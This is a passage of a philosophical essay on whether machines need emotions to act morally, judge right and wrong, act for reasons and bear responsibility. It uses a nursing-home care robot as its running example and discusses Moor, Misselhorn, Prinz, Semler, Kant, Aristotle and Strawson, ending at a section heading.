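# Emotion and Morality in Machines: Does Moral Capacity Require Emotional Capacity?

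## What it means to say that a machine needs emotions to be moral

Machine ethics, a field shared between philosophy and computer science, studies whether computers and robots can make moral decisions and whether people should let them. Researchers in the field disagree about whether a machine would need emotions to do so. Mark Coeckelbergh, in *Moral appearances* (2010), described the worry that if morality depends on emotions, it seems nobody can build a moral robot, because present robots have no consciousness, mental states or feelings. Programmers could still make such robots follow rules, but Coeckelbergh likened the result to a psychopath and thought it dangerous. He went on to argue, however, that robots might one day learn to create a good enough appearance of emotion. James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), was inclined to think that a machine would not need emotions.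 A chess program plays good chess without consciousness, and Moor thought that in ethics too, what matters most is whether the machine gets the necessary information and processes it acceptably. It could infer facts about human emotions without feeling them.

People who argue about whether a machine needs emotions to be moral often mean different things by "moral", "emotion" and "needs", so they may not be answering the same question. An example helps to separate these meanings. Suppose a care robot in a nursing home is lifting an elderly woman out of bed, which the staff have scheduled because she gets pressure sores if she lies still for too long. Halfway up, she cries out in pain and asks the robot to stop. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, gives milder cases: how insistently a care system should remind someone to take a medicine, or how long it should wait before telling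 relatives that someone has not moved. In all of these cases, concern for the person's health or safety conflicts with letting them decide for themselves.

### Four moral capacities

The minimum requirement is that the robot act within moral norms, which here means stopping and lowering her gently. A sensor that cuts the motor above a certain force, or at the word "stop", could produce this behaviour without the robot understanding anything. Similarly, Immanuel Kant described a merchant who deals honestly because it is good for business, and so conforms to duty without acting from duty.

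Judging right and wrong is a further capacity. It may not be obvious what the robot should do, since stopping halfway could leave the woman hanging in a sling, and skipping the lift could make her sores worse. A robot that can judge weighs such considerations and reaches a verdict, and may be able to defend it. Moor thought the defence would be a better test of competence than whether the verdict matched a human one, since people disagree so often about ethics.

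The robot could also judge correctly and then carry on lifting, or stop for some unrelated reason, say because complaints lower its performance score. A robot moved by moral reasons would stop because she is in pain, or because she said no. In the standard theory, which Misselhorn traces to David Hume, a reason for acting combines a belief (this is hurting her) with a "pro-attitude", a state such as a desire (that she not suffer). Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have either. On a view often ascribed to Daniel Dennett, a machine has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is the best way to predict its behaviour. Others require inner states that function as beliefs and desires, and John Searle argued that a program which only manipulates symbols understands nothing. Misselhorn proposes that machines can have "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which function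 like beliefs and desires but involve no consciousness and get their meaning from programmers and users.

Finally, being moral can mean being accountable. Suppose the robot does not stop and injures the woman's shoulder. Can anyone properly blame the robot, rather than the manufacturer or the nursing home? *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reports that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders call an agent morally accountable for anything it causes that people can assess morally, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentional states. In that usage, the robot is accountable for the injury because it caused it. The dispute about emotion concerns whether the robot could also deserve blame and owe the woman an answer. Moor was content to hold robots causally responsible and then repair them. Misselhorn denies that machines with merely functional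 states bear moral responsibility, arguing that responsibility requires free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something).

### Moral agents, moral patients and Moor's four levels

A moral agent is a being that can do right or wrong. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, because its interests count for their own sake. Coeckelbergh (2014) asks whether robots are tools, moral agents, moral patients, or both agents and patients. The woman in the bed is a patient in both the medical and moral senses, and she is also a moral agent. Whether the robot must have emotions to be moral is a question about agency, although a robot that could suffer might have moral claims of its own. Kenneth Himma's definition of a moral agent, which Tolmeijer and colleagues quote, lists the capacities to choose freely, to deliberate about what one ought to do, and to understand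 and apply moral rules correctly in paradigm cases. The definition does not include emotion, though Himma does claim that a moral agent must be conscious.

Many writers on machine ethics sort machines by Moor's four-level scale. The lowest level is ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Moor mentions a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time, and the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. A plain motorised hoist would also qualify. The next level is implicit ethical agents, which have ethical considerations, typically safety, built into their design. Examples include a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out, and a hoist with a force cut-off.

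An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A care robot of this kind would weigh the woman's refusal against the risk of sores. Moor describes such machines as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. Misselhorn makes a weaker claim, placing them somewhere between Kant's merchant and a person who acts from duty, because they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and normal adult humans are the prime example. Moor advised researchers to aim for explicit agents and to leave open whether a machine could ever be a full one.

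Moor's levels do not exactly match the four moral capacities. An implicit agent acts within norms over a narrow range. An explicit agent also judges, but whether it is moved by moral reasons depends on what one accepts as having a reason. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) also conceded that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines a moral agent, which leaves it open whether an autopilot is an agent at all. The scale is still in use, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassesses its value for regulation in light of the European Union's AI Act. It has no separate level for emotion. Moor discusses emotion among the obstacles, granting that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook what people need, but suggesting that a database of human needs and the behaviour that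 reveals them might compensate.

### Four emotional capacities

Emotion has no agreed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) starts with the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. Her fear has several components: she appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her eyes widen and her jaw drops, she tends to flee, and her attention fixes on the animal. Theorists disagree about which components are essential. One tradition identifies emotions with conscious feelings, another with evaluations of the situation, which psychologists call appraisals, and a third with motivational states. According to the entry, every theory has counterexamples, and recent theorists tend to combine the traditions.

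Whether a machine can have emotions depends on which part of an emotion is essential. A robot that feels nothing has no emotions if the essential part is the feeling, but it might have them if the essential part is an appraisal or a motivation. It is therefore safer to name the particular capacity at issue.

The robot recognises emotion when it infers from the woman's cry, grimace and words that she is in distress. It expresses emotion when, for instance, it apologises in a low voice with a concerned look on its face or screen. Engineers have worked on both for years in a field called affective computing.

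A functional emotion is an internal state that affects the robot's processing and behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the robot feels anything. Her cry might raise an internal variable that lowers the priority of the lifting schedule, slows the robot's arms and makes it check on her more often for the next hour. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase for such states and say it does not imply human-like feeling. One of their examples is the humanoid robot iCub, which, when fitted with battery sensors, moves more cautiously as its power runs down. They call this behaviour "anxiety-like". Researchers have since reported functional emotions inside language models, the programs behind chatbots. Feeling, finally, is conscious experience. If the robot had feelings in this sense, there would be something it is like for it to hear her cry.

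The psychologist Jonathan Haidt defines moral emotions as those linked to the interests or welfare of society, or at least of people other than the one who has the emotion. He sorted the main ones into families: contempt, anger and disgust condemn others; shame, embarrassment and guilt concern oneself; compassion responds to suffering; and gratitude and elevation (the uplift people get from seeing someone act well) respond to goodness. Some emotions are moral only in some cases. A nurse's anger is a moral emotion when it is directed at whoever programmed the lift, but not when it is directed at a jammed drawer. It is hard to think of a non-moral case of guilt. Misselhorn holds that moral emotions involve consciousness. If so, a state in the robot that only functioned like guilt would not be guilt. Someone who defines emotions by what they do could disagree.

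Writers also use "perception-based" in two senses when they describe machines as emotional or moral. It can refer to what the machine perceives, so that the robot counts as morally capable because it detects the woman's distress and attends to it. This is somewhat like theories that treat moral capacity as sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation. It can also refer to how people perceive the machine, so that the robot counts as moral because the woman and her family see it as caring. Coeckelbergh (2009), in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, uses "perception" in this second sense when he asks about the moral significance of how artificial agents appear, are perceived and perform. A robot can easily meet one standard without meeting the other. It might read her distress perfectly but seem cold because its face is blank, or it might seem kind only because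 it is programmed to wince at set times. An expression-based view concerns what the machine shows in its face, voice, words and acts, whereas attribution is an observer's belief that an emotion or a mind lies behind that expression.

### Sixteen claims

With four moral and four emotional capacities, "morality requires emotion" turns into sixteen separate claims. Here they are for the care robot.

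| | Recognising emotion | Expressing emotion | Functional emotion | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Acting within moral norms** | It cannot stop at the right moment unless it detects her distress. | It cannot treat her decently unless its voice or face shows concern. | It cannot stop dependably unless her cry shifts its priorities as alarm would. | It cannot stop dependably unless it feels alarm at her cry. |
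| **Judging right and wrong** | It cannot tell that the lift is wrong unless it detects her distress. | It does not judge the lift wrong unless it can show disapproval. | It does not judge the lift wrong unless it has a state that works as disapproval does. | It does not judge the lift wrong unless it feels disapproval. |
| **Being moved by moral reasons** | Her distress cannot be its reason for stopping unless it detects that distress. | It does not stop for her sake unless it shows concern for her. | It does not stop for her sake unless a state that works as compassion makes it stop. | It does not stop for her sake unless it feels compassion. |
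| **Being accountable** | Nobody can fairly blame it unless it can recognise their anger. | Nobody can fairly blame it unless it can show remorse. | Nobody can fairly blame it unless it has a state that works as guilt and changes what it does next. | Nobody can fairly blame it unless it can feel guilt. |

A person can accept some of these and reject others without contradiction. Moor, for example, accepts that a robot must know about human emotions to serve people well, but sees no need for it to feel them. It also matters which emotion is meant. According to Passos-Ferreira's *In defense of empathy*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz denies that empathy has any foundational or causal role in morality and even thinks it harmful. But according to Alves (2013), in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for making moral judgments?*, Prinz also holds that nobody can possess ordinary moral concepts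 such as right and wrong without having emotions.

### Four kinds of requirement

The word "requires" is also ambiguous. In *Against Empathy*, Prinz separately considers several ways empathy might be a precondition of morality, starting with whether it is a constituent of moral approval. Passos-Ferreira counts five in Prinz's work: constitutional, epistemological, developmental, motivational and normative. A slightly different division is useful for machines.

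Moral judgement might require emotion by definition, just as being a bachelor requires being unmarried. On this view, a verdict without any feeling behind it is not a moral judgement, however well it agrees with ours. Prinz's claim about moral concepts comes close to this, although Alves notes that Prinz does not offer it as an analysis of words on the model of "bachelor". If such a requirement holds, a robot's good conduct is not evidence against it.

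Emotion might instead be needed to learn morality. Prinz rejected the claim that moral decision making cannot develop without empathy, and *From ape empathy to human morality?* reassesses it. Even if the claim is true of children, it may not be true of robots, which could acquire morality in other ways. Moor mentions writing a large program by hand, training a neural network and simulating evolution. Engineers can also copy what one robot has learned into another.

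If machines need emotions to perform well morally, they may need them to varying degrees. A robot without emotions might respond well to the woman who shouts "stop" but fail the one who goes rigid and says nothing. Misselhorn records the opposite claim, that machines would behave better than people because irrational impulses and emotional distress do not disturb them. Both claims could be tested, at least in principle, by observing what robots do.

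Finally, a machine might need emotion for others to accept it as moral. Residents and their families may refuse to treat anything as moral if it seems not to care. This claim is about observers, so a machine might meet the requirement by showing emotion, even if it felt nothing.

The claim that the robot must be able to feel guilt to be accountable can be read in four ways. As a claim about definition, it means that part of being answerable for an injury is being able to feel guilty about it. As a claim about learning, it means that nothing comes to understand what it owes to others without having felt guilt. As a claim about performance, it means that a robot with guilt makes amends more reliably than one without. As a claim about acceptance, it means that the woman's family will not take an apology from something they believe feels nothing.

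### Sentimentalism and rationalism

Sentimentalists hold that emotions and desires have a leading role in morality. The tradition took shape in eighteenth-century Britain with the Earl of Shaftesbury, Francis Hutcheson, David Hume and Adam Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* (2014) separates four versions. Explanatory sentimentalists think that emotions explain why people make the moral judgements they do. Judgement sentimentalists think that a moral judgement is at least partly an emotional response, or else a judgement about such responses. Metaphysical sentimentalists tie moral facts themselves to our responses, and epistemic sentimentalists give emotion a central role in justifying or understanding moral claims. One can hold any of these views without the others, and they have different consequences for the care robot. If emotions only explain how humans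 come to think the lift wrong, a robot without emotions might reach the same judgement in another way, but it could not if the judgement consists of an emotional response. Sentimentalists can still value reasoning. Hume thought that sentiment gives the final verdict, but that much reasoning often has to come first.

In *Moral rationalism vs. Moral sentimentalism*, Gill (2007) contrasts the early modern rationalists Ralph Cudworth, Samuel Clarke and John Balguy, who held that morality originates in reason alone, with sentimentalists who held that it originates at least partly in sentiment. The rationalists, who liked to compare morality with mathematics, took the more exclusive position, since a sentimentalist can still give reason a large role. Birondo, in *Rationalism in Ethics*, describes rationalism as a cluster of theses that each connect some aspect of ethical experience to reason. Some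 concern where moral obligations come from, and others concern how people arrive at their judgements. Joshua May, a current defender of the psychological kind, argues that moral judgements typically come from reasoning, much of it fast and unconscious. A rationalist about judgement may still think that the care robot has to read the woman's face, because her distress is one of the facts it must reason from.

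## Arguments about whether moral judgement requires feeling

Suppose the care robot has read the woman's face correctly and registered that she is in pain and has said no. A rationalist may think it now has the facts it needs to work out that it should stop. A sentimentalist may answer that a being which has never disapproved of anything can know that hurting her breaks the rules, but cannot grasp that it is wrong. The case against moral judgement in machines then goes as follows:

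1. To judge that an act is wrong, one must grasp that it is wrong, and not merely that it is against the rules.
2. To grasp that an act is wrong, one must be able to have moral emotions.
3. Machines cannot have moral emotions.
4. Therefore, machines cannot judge that an act is wrong.

The difference between being wrong and being against the rules becomes clear when the rules change. If the nursing home bans trainers, a nurse who wears them breaks a rule, but the manager can make wearing them acceptable by lifting the ban. The manager cannot make it acceptable to hurt residents for convenience. Someone who treated both rules alike, and considered only what the staff handbook currently said, would be reporting its contents rather than making a moral judgement. The first premise is therefore plausible, and most of the dispute concerns the other two.

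It also helps to distinguish verdict, understanding and motivation. The verdict is just the answer that carrying on with the lift is wrong. People understand the verdict if they grasp why carrying on is wrong and can apply the reason to other cases. Motivation is whatever makes them act on the verdict and stop. Hardly anyone denies that a machine can produce verdicts that agree with ours. The arguments for the second premise are mostly about understanding, though some are really about motivation.

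### Hume, Prinz and Nichols on disapproval

In his Treatise of Human Nature, Hume argued that however closely readers examine a wilful murder, they will find only motives, passions and thoughts, and will not find the vice until they look within themselves and find a feeling of disapproval. Similarly, the care robot could keep a complete record of the lift, including the force on the woman's shoulder and the moment she said "stop", and the record would not contain the lift's wrongness.

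Jesse Prinz holds that to judge something wrong is to have a sentiment against it. He defines a sentiment as a standing disposition to have emotions, such as anger at other people who do the thing and guilt at doing it oneself. A tired nurse who says for the tenth time that nobody should leave residents in wet sheets may feel nothing, but she still has the disposition. Unemotional judgements therefore do not refute Prinz. A counterexample would have to be a being that makes moral judgements without having the disposition at all, which is why both sides are so interested in psychopathy.

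Shaun Nichols thinks emotion has a different role, which is to make people treat some rules as more than convention. In his account, people have a set of rules about what one may not do, and they treat a rule this way when they also react emotionally to what it forbids. He asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it. They tended to think this would be wrong even if the host allowed it, but that the host could permit ordinary bad manners. People who were less easily disgusted were more willing to defer to the host.

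Nichols's experiment suggests that emotion can make people feel that a rule does not depend on authority. However, spitting in one's own glass harms nobody, and many people would call it merely bad manners. If they are right, disgust made the participants worse at telling moral wrongs from breaches of manners. The finding is also about human minds. A robot that treated the woman's pain as a reason to stop, whatever the manager said, would also be judging independently of authority, and the experiment does not show that it would need emotion to do so.

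Hume's murder example is also a weaker objection to moral judgement by machines than it seems. If a moral judgement can be a judgement about emotional responses, as some sentimentalists hold, a robot could judge that people would disapprove of an act without disapproving of it itself, much as a colour-blind decorator can learn which shades clash. Tomczak (2023) makes a similar proposal in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*. Smith thought people should judge their conduct by asking how an impartial spectator would feel about it. Tomczak suggests that an AI system with wider knowledge of human circumstances could help to fill this role, providing a dispassionate check while people still make the judgements themselves. He doubts that rules alone would be enough, because the system would also need to understand emotions, but he does not explain whether it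 could understand them without having any.

### Rodogno on understanding wrongness

In "Robots and the Limits of Morality", a chapter of the 2016 collection *Social Robots*, Raffaele Rodogno argues that a machine without emotions could not make moral judgements, at least not well enough. Semler (2025) sets out and criticises this argument in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Rodogno is a neo-sentimentalist. Neo-sentimentalists typically think that to call an act wrong is to say that certain emotions, such as guilt in the person who did it, would be a fitting response. Rodogno says that to use the concept correctly, one must "master the normative attribution of certain emotions", that is, know when people ought to have them.

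Rodogno compares "wrong" with "red" to explain why an outsider could not master this. In his example, a blind woman has a device that reports the light frequencies of everything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colour that sighted people draw. But she cannot grasp how colours connect with moods such as calm or tiredness, because those connections depend on what the colours look like. Rodogno thinks someone without moral emotions will similarly miss part of what it means for an act to be wrong.

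Semler makes three replies. The first is that Rodogno's standard for having a concept is too strict. It would be odd to say that the blind woman has no concept of red just because she cannot make a few inferences. Philosophers who discuss Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts but has lived in a black-and-white room, generally assume that she has the concept of red before she sees it. The second reply is that the blind woman can learn the missing connections. She can find out that blue calms people and study the neural mechanism, or guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Third, Semler thinks we should not simply assume that a being without emotions would misuse the word "wrong". A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experiences, would use it just as we do.

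The first reply seems right to me as far as having the concept goes, and it leaves open how much understanding comes with it.

The second is weaker than it looks. Rodogno's point is about when people *ought* to feel guilty, and a study of when they do feel guilty will not settle that. But people often argue about misplaced guilt, for instance when they tell a driver that an accident was not her fault, and a machine could learn from those arguments.

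A further limitation of the zombie example is that it cannot show that judging is possible without functional emotion. A zombie duplicates every human function, so it has functional guilt and functional compassion and lacks only the feeling. If the example works, it shows that judging does not require feeling, but a robot with no emotional states of any kind would be very different from a zombie.

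### Understanding without having felt anything

Semler also describes what moral understanding involves, using a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills. People who understand why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation and give one in their own words. They can infer the verdict from the reason, identify the reason behind a verdict, and do both in similar cases. The care robot should be able to say that the lift is wrong because the woman refused. It should also be able to work out that bathing her against her will would be wrong for the same reason, and that her refusal carries less weight if the building is on fire. Semler argues that none of these abilities involves feeling.

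One objection is that they leave out empathy. Semler replies by separating cognitive empathy, the ability to represent what someone else is feeling, from affective empathy, which is sharing the feeling. She thinks cognitive empathy gives an agent all the information it needs. Elisa Aaltola has argued from psychopathy and autism that affective empathy is the one that matters, but those cases have other explanations.

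Another philosopher, Carissa Véliz, makes a more modest demand. She accepts that a competent moral agent doesn't need to have experienced every kind of pain, but thinks it needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler replies that a person who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that someone else is one, and that people understand it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like. Semler adds that someone who assumes her own ordinary sadness tells her what depression is like may understand less than she thinks.

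These examples show that one can understand a wrong without having experienced it. They do not count against Véliz's claim, because everyone in them has felt pain of some kind and may be relying on it. Semler acknowledges that her view is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She ends by asking her opponents to explain what a minimal acquaintance with pain adds to the knowledge that pain is bad. The request is reasonable, but the lack of an answer so far is not much evidence that the robot could do without that acquaintance.

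### Whether machines can have moral emotions

Whether the third premise is true depends on which emotional capacity it refers to. Pereira and Lopes (2020), in *Cognition with or Without Emotions?*, dispute the common claim that machines will never have emotional motives because they have no endocrine system. They argue that this claim ignores the function of emotions, which is to prepare an organism's possible responses in advance. A machine that can work out what would happen under different conditions could prepare its responses too. They expect computers to have something that plays the part fear or sadness plays in human decisions, but they do not expect computers to be fearful or sad.

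Misselhorn points out that whether two states are functionally equivalent always depends on the kind of functionalism one adopts. Analytic functionalism defines a mental state by its role in common-sense psychology. By that standard, a robot might have guilt if registering that it had harmed someone put it in a state that led it to apologise and take more care. Psycho-functionalism defines the state by its role in scientific psychology, possibly down to the level of neurons, so the same robot might have nothing like guilt. She concedes that the quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires in her own account capture only the cognitive side of morality, and that a functional account can cover the emotional side only to the extent that one can model emotions apart from how they feel.

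She does not think emotions in general are beyond machines, because researchers have been working on emotional AI since the 1980s. She sees moral emotions as the difficulty because she ties them to consciousness, and she sees serious doubt about whether anyone can model consciousness computationally.

This is a problem for the whole argument, which is valid only if "moral emotions" means the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means functional emotions, the third premise is doubtful. If it means feelings, the third premise is easier to defend, but the second needs an argument like Rodogno's or Véliz's to show that the feeling itself matters. Nichols's experiment does not show this, because it does not separate what disgust feels like from what it does.

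### Reason without emotion

Some researchers think machines would be better at ethics without emotions. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, who were among the founders of machine ethics, argued in 2007 that people often get carried away by their emotions and fail to do what they know is right. They also argued that a machine could take suffering into account without having emotions. In their part of *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), they add that ethical machines will lack the qualities that make humans responsible. They call this "a good feature" because they do not want machines to be able to act unethically and want the blame to fall on the people who design and build them.

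A robot without anger will not handle a resident roughly because she hit it, but that is no reason to leave out compassion too. Semler thinks feeling is unnecessary but grants that humans without it might struggle to notice moral situations and act in time. A robot without feeling would need some other way to notice when a resident goes rigid and says nothing. It could also seriously harm her by misjudging her, so removing emotions would not make it unable to act wrongly. Anderson and Anderson's argument is about verdicts and conduct, so Prinz could accept that an emotionless machine would behave better than a nurse and still deny that it made moral judgements.

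Immanuel Kant's reply to sentimentalism is more fundamental, because he denied that duty comes from feeling at all. He held that an act is a duty if reason requires it, whatever anyone wants. In the Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals, he describes a kind man whose grief has extinguished his sympathy for others. The man still helps someone because he ought to, and Kant says that his helping now has real moral worth for the first time. If Kant is right, the lack of sympathy does not in itself disqualify the robot.

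Kant left some room for emotion, though scholars disagree about how much. He thought that recognising the moral law produces a feeling of respect. Some scholars read him as saying that the recognition itself moves a person to act and the feeling is a by-product, while others think he meant that human beings need the feeling in order to be moved. In the later Metaphysics of Morals, he says that a human being with no moral feeling would be "morally dead", and that people should not avoid sickrooms, because visiting the sick keeps compassion alive.

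Defenders of moral machines can answer that Kant was describing creatures whose inclinations can conflict with duty. He thought a perfectly holy will would have no such inclinations and would experience no "ought". A robot also lacks inclinations, but if, as Misselhorn holds, it has no will, it cannot have a holy one. Kant also thought that moral agents must be free and give themselves the moral law, whereas a robot's principles come from its makers. So Kant's view may help answer the objection that machines lack feeling, but his own standard could be harder for them to meet.

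### Virtue and right feeling

Aristotle would have thought less of Kant's grieving man than Kant did. In the Nicomachean Ethics, he distinguishes doing what a virtuous person would do from doing it virtuously, which requires knowing what one is doing, choosing it for its own sake, and acting from a firm and settled character. Virtue concerns feelings as well as actions, and a generous person enjoys giving. Someone who gives reluctantly is self-controlled, which is good, but is not yet generous.

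If right feeling is part of virtue, a robot that feels nothing cannot be virtuous, however gently it acts. The Aristotelian case does not rest only on this definition, which someone might say rules machines out from the start. Virtue also takes practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. People acquire it through years of practice and guide it by a view of what makes a human life go well, and a robot has no such life to draw on. A robot that learns from examples might behave as if it had practical wisdom, and opinions differ on whether that would be enough. *Clockwork Courage* (Okamoto, 2023) defends the idea of virtuous robots.

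None of this supports the claim that moral *judgement* requires feeling. Aristotle's self-controlled person judges correctly and acts on that judgement, and their only failing is that they don't want to. Similarly, a robot could lack kindness in Aristotle's sense and still be right about what to do and why.

### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, writing about autonomous weapons, also argue that conduct is not enough. John Danaher's blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) sets out their first argument. A machine could exercise moral judgement only if someone could codify moral judgement, that is, reduce it to a complete list of principles, which they say nobody can do. John McDowell held that, however subtle the code, there will be cases in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. Purves and his co-authors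 do not settle what judgement requires instead. They mention conscious feeling, practical wisdom, and the process of adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit together, and they think a computer is capable of none of them.

Feeling is therefore only one of several candidates in this argument. Danaher objects that programmers need not write the principles down, because a machine-learning system can infer its own from large numbers of cases, as many AI systems now do. Semler adds that if codifying is the problem, the cause is how people program machines, not the absence of consciousness. The general principle may also set a higher standard than a useful machine needs to meet. Misselhorn cites Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons, who deny that exceptionless principles can capture all of morality but accept that principles can capture part of it.

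The second argument grants that a machine might do as well as a human. Danaher imagines a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads the scene, and a machine that cannot act on moral reasons but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. It seems perverse to prefer the soldier. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser reply that people who kill in war must do so for the right reasons. They compare the machine with a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets but is glad of the chance to kill them, and with a sociopath who obeys the laws of war without caring about anyone. Most of us would be uneasy about sending either to war, even if they made no mistakes. Purves and his colleagues do not call for an absolute ban, and accept that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection.

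The comparison with the racist is weak because he has a bad reason and the machine, on their view, has none. The sociopath is a closer comparison, but part of the unease about him may come from what he might do on another day, and a machine could be more predictable. Other philosophers have criticized the argument directly. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, points out that real soldiers do not always act as they ideally should either, and *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in Res Publica, also rejects the argument.

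Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue that AI cannot act for reasons because doing so takes certain attitudes, such as a belief paired with a desire, or treating something as counting in favour of an act, and AI has none of these. This claim is about beliefs and desires, and would need a further step to become one about emotion. Two of them later took that step with Brian Talbot, arguing that robots cannot act for reasons because they are not conscious. Semler objects that they do not explain why acting for a reason requires consciousness. She thinks a robot has acted for a moral reason if it believes that helping a stranger is right, wants to do what is right, and helps the stranger because of this.

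### Whether motivation needs a feeling

Semler's example assumes that a robot can want something. Hume argued that morality cannot come from reason alone, because morality moves people to act and reason alone does not. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* similarly describes moral judgements as the point where thought becomes practical. Internalists believe that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation. If they are right, a robot that says the lift is wrong but does not change its priorities at all has not made a moral judgement. Externalists think the robot may have judged correctly without being motivated by its judgement.

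Even if Hume is right that action needs a desire, the desire may not have to be felt. Hume wrote of calm passions, which people know more by their effects than by any sensation. Semler quotes Philip Pettit's summary of the modern Humean view, which defines desire "by function, not by the presence of any particular feeling". A teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any yearning for it. Some philosophers define desire by pleasure, but if the pleasure comes from getting what one wants, it is hard to see how it could also be the wanting.

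On the functional view, the robot needs only a goal-like state. A thermostat has something like a goal, but nobody thinks it is moved by reasons. For Semler, an agent that responds to moral reasons must also be able to weigh them against one another, and would have decided differently had the reasons been different. The care robot's designers could use this to test what its goal is. They could stop counting complaints and see whether it still stops when she cries out. They could also have her say that it hurts but that she wants to get up, and see whether it carries on. If its behaviour in all such tests depends on her welfare and wishes rather than its performance score, there is a fair case that it stops for her sake.

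Véliz would not be satisfied, because she thinks people are motivated morally by imagining the pleasure or pain they might cause, and that without this an agent does not care about anyone. Semler grants that her robot would not care in that way, but she notes that most philosophers reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure. If a human can help someone because it is right, regardless of how it will feel, then anticipated feelings are not the only possible motive. She also suggests that an unfeeling agent might have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would not enjoy satisfying them.

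This answers the claim that the robot would have to expect a reward or a pang of guilt, but it does less to answer the worry about caring. When a nurse cares about a resident, the resident's suffering is bad for the nurse too. Nothing is bad for the robot in that sense, and it would not mind if an engineer reversed its goal. Whether that matters depends on whether "for her sake" describes what the robot's goal is about or what it is like to have that goal. The behavioural tests can assess only what the goal is about.

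### What the robot would still lack

Suppose the robot passes all of these tests. It lowers the woman into bed and explains that she was in pain and had refused, and that the risk of sores can wait until a nurse has seen her. It gives sensible answers about other residents, and it would have done the same with nobody watching. By Semler's standard, it has judged the case and understood it. Semler says such an agent would never have suffered, would not share other people's feelings, would not be angry or pained at injustice, and would take no pleasure in doing right.

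Those absences would be easiest to notice when the right act hurts someone. If there really were a fire, the robot would have to lift the woman while she screamed at it to stop. A good nurse in its place would know she was right to do it and would still feel awful. The robot could record that it had overridden a strong reason, and this record could have most of the effects of regret, making the robot apologise, explain itself and handle her more carefully the next day. A sentimentalist like Prinz might say that without any disposition to feel regret, the robot never grasped what was bad about hurting her. But the robot can say what was bad about it and act accordingly, and it is difficult to name a further fact about her that it has failed to understand.

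## Arguments about whether responsibility requires feeling

Suppose the woman cries out and says "stop", but the care robot carries on lifting and tears a tendon in her shoulder. It then apologises. Her daughter is furious with the robot, and a nurse tells her there is no point in blaming something that has no feelings. The nurse could mean that the robot does not deserve blame, or only that blaming it would do no good. Philosophers have defended both claims, with different arguments.

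### Strawson on resentment and guilt

Many of these arguments start from P. F. Strawson's essay "Freedom and Resentment" (1962). Philosophers had long argued about whether anyone can deserve blame if earlier causes determine everything people do. Strawson looked instead at how people respond to one another. A man who treads on your hand by accident may hurt you as much as a man who does it out of contempt, but you will probably resent only the contemptuous one, because you resent his attitude to you. Strawson called such responses reactive attitudes. They include gratitude or resentment for how others treat us, indignation at how they treat someone else, and guilt about how we have treated them. On his account, to hold people responsible is to expect some regard from them and be ready to respond in these ways when they show it or fail to.

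Sometimes people stop resenting someone because that person has an excuse. If a nurse injured a patient because somebody bumped into her during a lift, the patient's daughter will stop resenting the nurse for the injury but still regard her as a responsible adult. A toddler, or someone having a psychotic episode, has an exemption instead. Strawson thought we then take an "objective attitude" and see the person as someone to manage, treat or train. People who say there is no point in blaming a robot think it has a permanent exemption.

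Strawson was writing about people. To apply his account to robots, critics of robot responsibility add that blame is a way of addressing someone. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, discusses this idea and quotes Coleen Macnamara, who thinks that only those who can respond properly to blame are eligible for it. Responding properly, she says, "amounts to feeling guilt and expressing it via amends". The case against blaming robots is then:

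1. To blame someone is to demand that they acknowledge a wrong.
2. Acknowledging a wrong involves feeling guilty about it.
3. Robots cannot feel guilt.
4. Therefore, robots are not fit targets of blame.
5. Only fit targets of blame are morally responsible.
6. Therefore, robots are not morally responsible.

Dina Babushkina, whose objection Gogoshin also discusses, thinks that holding a robot to account is meaningless because it lacks the right psychology. It cannot feel hurt by condemnation, and if it cannot feel guilty, nobody can forgive it. If the second premise is right, the daughter could shout at the robot, hear it apologise, and watch it handle her mother more gently the next day, and still not get what she was asking for.

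That premise is open to doubt, because a surgeon who is numb with exhaustion can admit a mistake and change how she works without feeling guilty. A defender could reply that a disposition to feel guilt is enough, as it is in Prinz's account of moral judgement. The fifth premise is also doubtful. Gogoshin borrows Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being someone others ought to actively blame. A dead man can be blameworthy for an accident even though he can no longer respond to blame. But he could have responded when he caused the accident, and the robot never could, so the example gives little support to the claim that the robot can be blameworthy.

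### Moral zombies

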